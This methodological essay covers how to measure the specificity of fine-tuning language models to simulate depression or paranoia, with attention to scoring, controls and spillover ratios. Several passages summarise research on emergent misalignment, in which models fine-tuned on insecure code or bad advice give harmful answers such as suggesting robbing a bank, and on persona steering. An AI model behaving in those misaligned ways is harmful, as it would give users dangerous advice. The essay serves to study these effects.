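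| Scale | Why include it | Prediction for precise control | Prediction for a simulated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI, items on the six training symptoms | target | rises by at least 0.50 | the same |
| BDI, items on sleep, appetite, libido and suicidal thoughts | target, symptoms not in training | rises by at least 0.25 | the same |
| CES-D | second measure of depression | rises by at least 0.40 | the same |
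| DASS anxiety scale, without shared items | near construct | rises by at most 0.15 | rises clearly, but less than the BDI |
| GPTS | middle distance | rises by at most 0.10 | rises, but less than anxiety |
| Grandiosity scale | distant construct | rises by at most 0.05; may fall | the same |

For a model of Rek's inpatients, the GPTS entry in the last column would change to "rises little or not at all".

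Milano and Marocco's depressed Qwen model scored 0.11 above the healthy model's average on the GPTS, a paranoia scale, which is just over the limit for precise control. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so it included values on both sides of that limit, and it would be wider if it counted the uncertainty in the healthy model's average. The result would therefore be inconclusive, and the researchers would have to test with more items before claiming that the training had spared paranoia.

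## Getting a score from a model

A limit such as "rises by at most 0.10" is useful only if 0.10 means roughly the same thing on every questionnaire and a trivial change in layout doesn't change the score. Both conditions depend on how the researcher turns a model's output into a score.

### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

The simplest method is to have the model answer an item many times and record the option it chooses each time. If 73 of 100 answers are severe, the item scores 0.73. By chance, another 100 answers could easily give 0.65 or 0.80. Over a whole questionnaire the errors partly cancel, so with 20 answers to each of 21 items, the average is usually within about 0.05 of its true value. Jung and colleagues ran each test five times per model, with different random seeds.

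Milano and Marocco avoided sampling. Their program stops at the point where the answer comes next and takes the model's raw numbers, called logits, for the permitted answers only. The restricted answer probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z_i is the logit of option i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the permitted options. All other tokens in the vocabulary drop out of the calculation. The item's score is the sum of the probabilities of the options that count as pathological.

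Here is the calculation for the BDI's sadness item, with invented logits:

| Option | Meaning | Logit | exp(logit) | Restricted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not sad | 2 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 2 | sad | 3 | 20.1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | sad all the time | 4 | 54.6 | 0.53 |
| 4 | unbearably sad | 3 | 20.1 | 0.20 |

The score is 0.73 if options 3 and 4 count as severe, and 0.93 if option 2 counts as well. Milano and Marocco write that they summed "the severe choices" but do not list them, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which options to count.

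The sum also ignores how probability is split between the severe options, so a model that puts 0.73 on option 3 gets the same score as one that puts 0.73 on option 4. A weighted average gives them different scores. With the BDI's own points (0 to 3), the item above scores 0 × 0.07 + 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.53 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.86.

Reading the probabilities of the answer options removes sampling error, so repeating a prompt adds information only if the researcher changes something in it, such as the order of the options.

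### What the restriction hides

Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on a token that begins a refusal, such as the "I" of "I'm an AI and don't have feelings". It puts 8% on the severe options and 2% on the mild ones. The restricted score is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80. A model that never refuses and puts 80% on the severe options gets the same score, although it would give a severe answer ten times as often in conversation.

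Milano and Marocco present this as an advantage because the measure "completely bypasses" the model's safety training. That is reasonable for finding which of the offered answers the model favours, but it becomes misleading if a reader takes 0.80 as a prediction of what the model would write.

The remedy is to report the total probability of the permitted answers before restricting the scoring to them, which is 0.10 in the example. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) calculated probabilities over the full vocabulary and then read off those of the answer tokens, which keeps this total available.

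Refusals are probably rare in Milano and Marocco's fine-tuned models, since training taught all of them to output a bare number. The risk is greater when comparing them with the original model. Fine-tuning may change both how readily a model answers in the required format and which answer it prefers, but the restricted score reflects only the change in preference.

Even when a model doesn't refuse, its most probable first token can disagree with the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the two differed in 51.4% of cases when Llama2-7b-Chat took a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that first-token answers became less robust as this mismatch grew, and recommends checking the written answer whenever the mismatch rate is unknown.

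Larger and newer models have the problem too. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models that simulated respondents to political surveys. It tested whether a simulated respondent gave the same answer when the options were reversed or labelled with letters or numbers. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

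| Method | Models with 7–8 billion weights | Models with 32–70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted first-token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Written answer, permitted options only | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, which the model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Milano and Marocco's models have 8 and 14 billion weights, which puts them at or near the range where restricted probabilities did worst. However, Ahnert and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to answer with a number, and such training should make the first token and the written answer agree more closely. The second method in the table is steadier but also rules out refusals, which only the third leaves visible. A sensible compromise is to use probabilities for the main score, let the model answer freely on a sample of items, and report how often the two agree.

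### Scales with different answer formats

Milano and Marocco scored the BDI over four levels of severity and the GPTS as a choice between two options, one of them paranoid. A model that answers at random scores 0.50 on the GPTS and 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 on the BDI, depending on whether one, two or three levels count as severe. The same score can therefore be above chance on one scale and below it on the other.

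A two-way choice also has no intermediate answers. A mildly suspicious model could choose 2 on the GPTS's usual five-step scale, but with two options its score depends on the gap between their logits. If the paranoid option's logit starts 4 below the other's and training raises it by 1, the score goes from 0.02 to 0.05. The same increase takes the score from 0.38 to 0.62 if the logit starts only 0.5 below. The score on a comparison scale that starts near zero can therefore barely change even when training has changed the model.

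The crossed design avoids part of this problem because the depressed and paranoid models can be compared on the same GPTS items in the same format. The mismatch still affects comparisons between scales. For example, the depressed Qwen model's rises on the BDI and the GPTS are in different units.

Researchers can keep each questionnaire's own answer steps, take the weighted average, and express it as a share of the range. The sadness item above would score 1.86 / 3 = 0.62, and a rating of 2 on the GPTS's scale from 1 to 5 would score 0.25. These units still aren't identical, since "a little" on one scale may be stronger than on another, but differences in numerical range no longer favour one scale. Researchers could instead give every questionnaire as a series of two-way choices, but this would be worse because it loses information about severity.

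### Whether the model learned a selection rule

Milano and Marocco write that their training task "explicitly instructed" the model to select a maladaptive option from a numbered list. A BDI item has almost the same layout, so the model may have learned to give the number of the worst option in any such list. That would produce a high BDI score without any broader change.

The crossed results count against the simplest form of this rule, because the paranoid model had the same practice with numbered lists and still scored only 0.23 on the BDI. A model could still be following a narrower rule and picking whichever option best fits the theme of its training. It could also have learned to prefer certain positions or digits in addition to having a real preference for content.

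Three changes to the test would help to expose such habits. Milano and Marocco describe none of them in their methods.

- Shuffle the options. If the model prefers the statement "sad all the time", its probability should follow the statement from position 3 to position 1. If the probability stays at position 3, the model has learned a position.
- Change the labels. Schwager and colleagues used Roman numerals, letters and arbitrary codes from x1 to x5. A preference that disappears when "4" becomes "x4" was a preference for the digit.
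- Add reverse-worded items, such as "I look forward to most days". A depressed respondent should disagree with these, whereas a model that always favours high numbers will agree.

The third change also allows a calculation. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and noise. Call the trait θ, the bias b and the midpoint of the answer scale m. The average raw answer to normally worded items is then F = θ + b, and the average raw answer to reverse-worded items is R = 2m − θ + b. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them the same way. Solving for each gives

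θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Two hypothetical models both average 4.6 on the normally worded items of a depression scale that runs from 1 to 5. The first averages 1.4 on the reverse-worded items, so its trait score is 4.6 and its bias is 0. The second averages 4.4 on those items, so its trait score is 3.1, almost the midpoint, and its bias is 1.5. The two models would get identical scores on a questionnaire without reverse-worded items.

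This second pattern is common. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. If traits drive the answers, the averages F and R should correlate negatively. For neuroticism, they correlated −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. Across the inventory's five traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still present.

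These models were in their default state and may differ little in personality. Fine-tuning towards depression could produce a trait difference large enough to outweigh the bias. The finding does not show that Milano and Marocco's scores are artefacts, but it makes this likely enough that it should be tested. The two formulas need only one model's averages, so a researcher can apply them before and after training to see which quantity changed.

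The main obstacle is the choice of questionnaires. Every item on the GPTS and the DASS is worded in the direction of the symptom, and every item on the BDI lists its statements from mild to severe. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would require no new wording, but they have not tested this. On the BDI, about half the items would list the most severe statement first.

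None of these changes can distinguish a model that answers as a depressed person would from one that has only learned to recognize the most depressed option, because both would give the same answers whatever the order or labels of the options. Telling them apart requires a test that doesn't list options.

### Order, labels and wording

Small models are very sensitive to the order of options. When Jung and colleagues reversed the answer scale, 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on a sexism questionnaire stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on a racism questionnaire. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN*, a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, that all nine models they had tested tended to choose the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last.

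The BDI puts its most severe statement last, so this preference would raise depression scores. It cannot have been overwhelming in Milano and Marocco's experiment, because the healthy Qwen model scored 0.13, but it could still have added to the depressed model's 0.88. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) illustrates the usual precaution of running every questionnaire in two versions with opposite option orders. Researchers should report both results as well as their average, because an average of 0.50 could come from 0.50 twice or from 0.90 and 0.10.

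Rewording the items generally disrupts the answers less. Jung and colleagues had 150 people answer original and rephrased items, and most of the models were about as consistent as the people. Changing the prompt's final punctuation from a colon to a question mark left at least 75% of answers unchanged in most models.

Schwager and colleagues measured these influences on a common scale. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models, with up to 14 billion weights, under five personas. For each item and persona they used 625 prompts with the same meaning, combining five versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the item and the option labels. They then measured how far, on average, probability had to move along the answer scale to turn one prompt's answer distribution into another's. On the Big Five questionnaire, this distance ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps on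 a five-point scale. In most models, the wording of the instructions and labels mattered more than the wording of the item or persona.

For Qwen3-14B, the average was 0.58 steps. Since a five-point scale spans four steps, this is about 0.15 of the range, more than the 0.11 by which Milano and Marocco's depressed Qwen model exceeded the healthy one on paranoia. The comparison is rough, because shifts on single items can cancel out over a questionnaire, and a prompt that shifts both models the same way doesn't change the difference between them. But a rise of 0.11 measured with a single prompt is weak evidence either way. It would be more convincing if it appeared with, say, ten versions of the instructions and labels, and the spread of results would show how far to trust it.

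### One item at a time or the whole questionnaire

Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three ways to present a questionnaire. The researcher can put each item in a new conversation, ask the items one after another in the same conversation, or put all of them in a single prompt.

Presenting a questionnaire one item per turn rather than all at once can move a model's score from one end of the scale to the other. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed commercial models as psychotherapy clients and then gave them clinical questionnaires using either format. The scores below are from a worry questionnaire, scored from 16 to 80, and an anxiety questionnaire, scored from 0 to 21.

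| Model | Worry, one item per turn | Worry, all at once | Anxiety, one item per turn | Anxiety, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Extended Thinking) | 80 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76 | 80 | 15 | 19 |

ChatGPT's worry score fell from the highest possible to the lowest when it received the whole questionnaire at once instead of one item at a time. Khadangi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Grok often identified the full questionnaire and then gave healthy answers. Gemini often identified it too but still reported symptoms. Recognition may not fully explain ChatGPT's drop, because the item-by-item version also let each answer build on the ones before it. Anxiety scores also depended on the therapist's tone. They were in the moderate or severe range for people in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and in none with a neutral one.

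Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as a default for simulated surveys, since in their largest model it matched the answers of human groups about 8% better than separate conversations and took less than half the computing time. A specificity check, however, tests whether training raised related scales, and a single prompt could raise them by itself. If a depressed model has just chosen 21 gloomy statements, its next answers may also be gloomy, which could raise its score on a paranoia scale that follows. Starting a new conversation for each item prevents this. It also makes the questionnaire harder to recognize, though a model may still recognize a famous item by itself.

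### Validity scales

Psychologists have long had to deal with people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a family of long true-or-false questionnaires, includes validity scales for detecting them. Three kinds matter here:

- Inconsistency scales pick up random answers (VRIN) and a habit of answering "true" or "false" whatever the statement (TRIN).
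- Exaggeration scales count unusual answers. As *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* explains, one version (F-r) uses answers that are rare in the general population, and another (Fp-r) uses answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients.
- Self-flattery scales detect people who deny ordinary faults. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* gives the example "I do not always tell the truth", to which a self-flattering respondent answers "false".

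Clinicians read these scales first because a person who ticks "true" throughout will also score high on many symptom scales, and those scores then mean nothing. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* excluded every patient with an invalid inconsistency score. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* also discarded such patients' other MMPI results, but it kept people with high exaggeration scores unless the scores were extreme, since having many real symptoms can raise them too.

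The same distinction applies to a depression-trained model. Inconsistent answers should disqualify its profile. F-r may well rise somewhat, because severe symptoms are rare in the general population. Fp-r is more informative because it should stay low if the model answers like a depressed patient but rise if the model picks the worst option on any list. The self-flattery scales are useful for checking whether the healthy-trained baseline's answers are implausibly virtuous.

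In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models three validity scales and the 15 content scales of the MMPI, which include depression, anxiety and cynicism. They described 100 personas in prompts rather than training the models, and added sentences that strengthened or weakened one trait at a time. The model judged each test statement true or false in a separate context.

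Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded it. For the other models they used VRIN, where 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation. The traditional cut-off for people is 80. Models above 80 gave untrustworthy results, and agreement among the items within each scale was already declining above 60. Below 80, most values of Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, were around 0.8, similar to those for people.

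That last result is weaker than it looks. Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-worded items, where response bias alone made the answers agree, but values near or below zero on balanced scales. *MindShift* also provides limited evidence about specificity. In the large Qwen and Llama models, strong descriptions moved the matching scale in the right direction 98–100% of the time, but the accuracy measure doesn't include changes on the other 14 scales.

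Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, proposes validity scales for models, though they apply to reports of confidence rather than personality. Twenty models answered 524 test items. After most answers, each model had to keep or withdraw the answer and say whether it would bet on being right. Six indices, loosely based on clinical ones, detect patterns such as keeping nearly every wrong answer or withdrawing most of the right ones. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed, and two more received a warning.

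In the 16 models that did not fail, the average correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct was 0.18. In the four that failed, it was −0.20. DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80, accounts for nearly all of that average, and the other three were close to zero. Cacioli describes the cut-offs as provisional because they come from testing 20 models once.

Most of these indices need a right answer to compare against, which a depression questionnaire doesn't have. The check for fixed responding still works, and so does Cacioli's method of testing the indices on eight artificial respondents, such as one that keeps every answer and one that answers at random. One of the eight passed the screen even though it kept 80% of its answers at random, so the screen can miss decisions that contain no information.

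Researchers can run artificial respondents through a personality test before training a model. A respondent that always picks the last option scores 1.0 on the BDI in its printed order, and also on the GPTS if the paranoid option always comes last. When the options are shuffled, its scores on both fall to chance. If a trained model's scores fall the same way after shuffling, its original profile reflected a habit of picking options by position rather than a trait.

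## Training control models

Researchers can use artificial respondents to find what score a fixed habit would produce on a questionnaire, but they have to train more models to learn what fine-tuning does to a language model. Each of these control models shares something with the depressed model, such as practice with numbered lists, but has not learned to prefer depressed reactions. If a control scores as high as the depressed model, the shared feature alone may explain the depressed model's score.

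### What each control rules out

| Control | What it shares with the depressed model | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | the original weights | The model already answered this way before training. |
| Healthy-trained baseline | the same, plus practice with scenarios and numbered answers | Practice with the format raises the score. |
| Model trained on random choices | the same practice, but with no consistent preference to learn | Any disturbance weakens the model's usual healthy answers. |
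| General negativity control | the same practice, plus a consistent preference for unpleasant reactions | The model has learned general gloom. |
| Model trained on a different disorder | the same practice, plus a consistent preference for the reactions of one disorder | Learning any disorder raises every clinical scale. |

The untouched model is the easiest control to add because it needs no training, and it makes the healthy-trained baseline easier to interpret. Suppose the untouched Qwen model scored 0.24 on the paranoia questionnaire, against 0.15 for the healthy model and 0.26 for the depressed one. Depression training would then have raised paranoia by only 0.02, and healthy training would have lowered it by 0.09. Without the untouched model's actual score, we can't tell how much of the 0.11 gap between the two trained models came from each kind of training.

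The random-choice control checks whether further training of any kind raises scores on every clinical questionnaire. It might, because developers train chat models to give sensible, mostly cheerful answers, and further training could weaken that tendency.

### The random and general negativity results

Milano and Marocco trained both extra controls from the Qwen model. They trained one on arbitrary choices and taught the other to pick negative reactions that they had not tied to any diagnostic criteria. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

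| Qwen control | BDI (depression) | GPTS (paranoia) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.32 [0.23, 0.41] | 0.36 [0.25, 0.47] |
| General negativity | 0.82 [0.69, 0.95] | 0.66 [0.52, 0.80] |

Random training raised both scores by about 0.2 over the healthy model. It also produced a higher paranoia score than depression training did (0.36 against 0.26), although the intervals overlap. The depressed model's small rise in paranoia may therefore have nothing to do with depression.

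Training on random choices teaches a model to have no preference, so it is not neutral. When the target is an arbitrary one of four numbers, a model does best by giving each a probability of 0.25. If this lack of preference carried over completely to a two-way choice, the paranoia score would be 0.50. The control's interval ends at 0.47, which suggests that the model kept some of its original preference for the trusting answer. Such training would raise a low starting score even if the model had learned nothing about suspicion.

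The general negativity result matters more because BDI scores alone cannot distinguish a model that learned depression from one that learned to be negative about everything. The negativity control scored 0.82 on the BDI and the depressed model scored 0.88, with intervals that mostly overlap. The paranoia scores separate the two models, since the depressed model's interval ends at 0.33 and the control's begins at 0.52. Nearly all the evidence that depression training had a specific effect comes from the paranoia scores.

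Paranoia training is easier to distinguish from general negativity. The paranoid model scores 0.92 on the GPTS, its target scale, which is above the control's entire interval. On the BDI it scores 0.23, far below the control's 0.82. This is probably because generally negative answers express sadness, guilt and hopelessness, whereas a paranoid answer has to make a claim about other people's intentions.

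The low paranoia score shows only that the depressed model learned something narrower than negativity about everything. It might have learned to be negative about itself but not about other people, which would cover shame, anxiety and low self-esteem as well as depression. The depressed model also scored high on anxiety, so an anxiety score for the negativity control would help, but Milano and Marocco report only BDI and GPTS scores for the two extra controls.

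It is also unclear what the negativity control learned, because Milano and Marocco print none of its training options. A language model asked for a negative reaction to a friend cancelling plans could write "nobody wants to see me", which is depressed, or "she is lying to me", which is suspicious. Training on a set full of such reactions would amount to depression and paranoia training combined, which would by itself produce high scores on both questionnaires. Before training, raters who don't know the purpose of the options could sort them into depressed, suspicious and otherwise negative, and the researcher could keep only the last group.

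### Why broad shifts are the outcome to expect

Other research on fine-tuning suggests that the negativity control's broad profile is normal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write code with security holes, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned, so neither the topic nor the question-and-answer format can explain the change.

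Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens an unpleasant one. This makes the bad advice more probable, which is what the training rewards, but it also brings out the character's other habits. To test this, they broke the model's internal activity down into many features and found one that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the effect. Depression training could cause spillover in the same way, by strengthening a generally unwell character.

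Persona vectors are a related tool. To find one, researchers collect responses that express a trait and responses that don't, average the model's internal activity over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) did this for 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. Adding a multiple of a trait's vector while the model writes, called steering, usually strengthens the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors also predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces, because moving along an existing "evil" direction is a more efficient solution for the model than learning insecure code by itself.

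Steering a model towards one trait also moves others, by widely varying amounts. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards "nervous" also raised "careless", but only 18% as much. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports much worse separation. Vectors for persistence and risk calibration moved their own traits by 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations, but both moved autonomy most, by 1.29, which a test of only the target traits would have missed.

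The closest parallel to personality training is a study by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three models towards each of 24 traits by prompting, worked examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and scored every trait each time. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target (median ratio 0.27). They had already removed test questions that picked up unintended traits, so overlapping questions are unlikely to explain most of this movement.

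Much of the movement in scores did not depend on the target trait, and Hunter and colleagues call this shared movement drift. After fine-tuning, the observed shift correlated 0.58 with the average shift from training on other traits, but only 0.32 with a forecast based on correlations found in people. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was strongly towards the base model, the version before a developer trains it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo part of the assistant training, which could be why training on random choices raised both clinical scores in Milano and Marocco's experiment.

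Fine-tuning can shift many behaviours at once, but by different amounts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They scored the results on eight harmful behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and on the usual single measure of misalignment. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the single measure, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise. The single measure did not show these differences, much as a BDI score alone does not distinguish depression from general negativity.

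Broad shifts are not inevitable either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice had that effect on all 12. They attribute the difference to how close the training data is to the test questions about harm and safety, which overlap with medical advice but not with code. This suggests that a depression-trained model would show more spillover to anxiety than to paranoia, which is the pattern Milano and Marocco found.

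Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, give reason to think that clean separation is possible. Using 406 fictional characters, they looked for directions inside Llama 3.3 70B that track the Big Five personality traits, and found five that were nearly at right angles to one another. A model can therefore represent traits separately, but fine-tuning may still move it along more than one direction. Traits can also weaken each other, as some pairs did when Zeng and colleagues steered a model towards two at once.

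### Controls the experiment lacks

Milano and Marocco's controls leave open whether a habit of choosing strong statements contributed to the scores. To test this, a researcher could train a model to pick the most extreme option in lists with no emotional content. For example, the options for describing a car park could be "half empty", "fairly full", "full" and "so full that cars are queuing in the street", with the last as the target. The researcher should shuffle the options so that the model can't learn to pick a position instead.

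A high BDI score from this control would mean that a preference for extreme answers alone can produce one. The paranoid model's low BDI score already makes that preference an unlikely explanation for the crossed results, but the preference could still explain the negativity control's high scores on both questionnaires. Adding a grandiosity scale would help to tell whether those scores reflect gloom or a preference for extreme answers.

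Consistent training on something harmless would be a better test of disturbance than training on random choices. Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on data meant to teach nothing in particular. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the traits about half as much as typical spillover did. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but innocent data. Of the coherent responses, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed answers. The equivalent for a personality study would be a model trained to always choose an eccentric but cheerful reaction, such as replying to the party invitation in rhyme.

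Controls also have to match the main training data in form. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If the depressed reactions are usually the longest in the list and the healthy ones the shortest, the two models may learn opposite preferences about length. Even a well-matched control can produce some of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a control in which the insecure code came with an educational purpose. This removed most of the misalignment in the original experiment, but a later study of open models still found significantly more misalignment than in the untouched model. Researchers should therefore report the control's score and not assume that the control has no effect.

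The most important omission is repeated training runs. A random seed sets things such as the order of the examples and the adapter's initial weights, so two runs that differ only in seed can produce different models. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment with one seed but not the other in three of their 12 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code control was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

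Milano and Marocco describe no repeated runs, so their intervals probably reflect variation between questionnaire items, not between trained models. A second depressed model might score 0.15 or 0.40 on paranoia. Their runs were only about 375 steps each, so training five seeds for every condition would be practical. Testing the models partway through training would also be useful. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the time misalignment appeared. Stopping earlier might give nearly the same depression score with less spillover.

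Finally, a trained model needs a test of general ability. A model that has become worse at reading will answer more erratically, which pushes low scores up towards chance and can look like spillover. Domingues and colleagues tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose. The model with the largest behavioural shift, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may have come from reduced ability.

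Milano and Marocco made a partial check with factual sentence openings such as "The capital of France is". They measured how far the next-word probabilities of the depressed and healthy models diverged, where 0 means no difference. For Qwen, the divergence was 0.10 on factual openings and 0.23 on psychological ones. For Llama, the figures were 0.13 and 0.19, with overlapping intervals, so the effect of training was not clearly confined to psychological content in that model. This measure does not show whether the models still got the facts right.

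An ability test in the questionnaire's format would be more useful. The researcher could show the depressed model a BDI item and ask which statement a cheerful person would choose. A model that answers correctly can still tell the options apart, even though it picks the depressed one when answering for itself. If it picks "unbearably sad" for the cheerful person too, it has probably learned to give that answer regardless of the question.

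## Computing how specific the change is

To interpret a score of 0.26 on the paranoia questionnaire (GPTS), we need to know what the model would have scored without depression training and how much its depression score changed. A researcher subtracts a baseline from each score, checks that the scales use comparable units, and divides the change in paranoia (the comparison scale) by the change in depression (the target scale).

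### Subtracting the baseline and taking the ratio

Training can change a score without teaching the trait it measures. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on data with no built-in preference for any animal and tracked the probability of each animal preference. Some probabilities rose, some fell, and some jumped and then came back. The paper recommends comparing any deliberately trained preference with this kind of neutral run rather than with zero change.

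In Milano and Marocco's experiment, the healthy-trained baseline does this job. The off-target ratio is

(C_trained − C_healthy) / (T_trained − T_healthy),

where C is the score on the comparison scale and T is the score on the target scale. For the Qwen models it works out as follows.

| Qwen model | Change on BDI (depression) | Change on GPTS (paranoia) | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 0.88 − 0.13 = 0.75 | 0.26 − 0.15 = 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.75 = 0.15 |
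| Paranoid | 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10 | 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.77 = 0.13 |
| General negativity | 0.82 − 0.13 = 0.69 | 0.66 − 0.15 = 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.69 = 0.74 |

A ratio of 0 means the comparison scale did not change, 1 means it moved as far as the target, and a negative ratio means it fell. The negativity control has no target scale, so the table lists the BDI as its target to test whether general negativity could be mistaken for depression. The control's ratio is five times the depressed model's.

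Dividing by the target change makes sense because stronger training tends to shift all the scales. Across 237 successful runs, Hunter and colleagues found that runs with larger intended shifts tended to have larger unintended ones (rank correlation 0.45). If depression had risen by only 0.20, a paranoia rise of 0.11 would be more worrying, and the ratio would be 0.55.

As a rough benchmark, the typical ratio in Hunter and colleagues' runs was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every training or prompting method and both model families. Milano and Marocco's ratios of 0.15 and 0.13 are lower, but each comes from a single comparison scale, whereas Hunter and colleagues averaged over all the other traits they measured.

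Including anxiety would make the depressed model look much less selective. Milano and Marocco give no number for the healthy model's anxiety, so the exact ratio is unknown. If that score was 0.30 or lower, the depressed model's 0.80 is a rise of at least 0.50. The depression score can't have risen by more than 1, so the ratio for anxiety would be at least 0.5. Researchers should report a ratio for each scale, because an average would hide the contrast between anxiety and paranoia.

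The choice of baseline can determine whether any spillover appears. Measured against the random-choice control, the depressed model's paranoia score is 0.10 lower and its ratio becomes −0.18. The paranoid model's ratio becomes −0.16. This baseline is lenient because training on arbitrary answers pushes low scores up towards chance. The healthy baseline is stricter here, but a researcher should choose the baseline before seeing the scores.

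### Units, floors and ceilings

The ratio divides a change on one questionnaire by a change on another, so using it assumes that a change of 0.10 means the same on both. That is doubtful here, since Milano and Marocco gave the BDI four answer options and the GPTS two. The crossed design shows how far each questionnaire rises when a model is trained to raise it: 0.77 for the GPTS in the paranoid model and 0.75 for the BDI in the depressed model. A researcher can avoid the problem by dividing each change by the full rise on the same questionnaire before taking the ratio. On this measure, the depressed model's paranoia rose by 14% of the full rise (0.11/0.77) and its depression by 100%.

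Floors and ceilings cause a different distortion. A score near 1 has little room to rise, and a score near 0 may hardly react to a real change in the model. Converting scores to log odds reduces this problem. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.50, about 2 for 0.88 and about 3 for 0.95. Suppose further training added 1 to the depressed model's log odds on both scales. Its depression score would rise from 0.88 to 0.95 and its paranoia score from 0.26 to 0.49. The paranoia score would rise about three times as much because the depression score was already close to its ceiling.

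Hunter and colleagues converted all their scores in this way. Their scores ran from 0 to 100, and the log odds of exactly 0 or 100 are infinite, so they first added 0.5 to each score and divided by 101. They then divided each trait's result by its standard deviation so that all 24 traits could be compared.

Here are the ratios for Milano and Marocco's models under each calculation. The log-odds column is approximate because it uses average scores, whereas Hunter and colleagues converted each answer before averaging.

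| Qwen model | Plain scores | Share of the full rise | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Paranoid | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| General negativity | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The choice of units hardly matters here. It would matter more if the healthy model had scored 0.01 on paranoia, or if a trained model had scored 0.99 on its target.

Converting the scores does not help when nearly every answer is at one end of the scale. In one analysis, Hunter and colleagues looked for traits where more than half the baseline answers scored 5 or less, or 95 or more. Such a trait can move in only one direction, so they discarded it if its shift was close to zero, since that shift carried no information. Similarly, when a comparison scale starts at its floor, a flat score is evidence that training spared it only if some other training has raised it, as paranoia training did for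 the GPTS.

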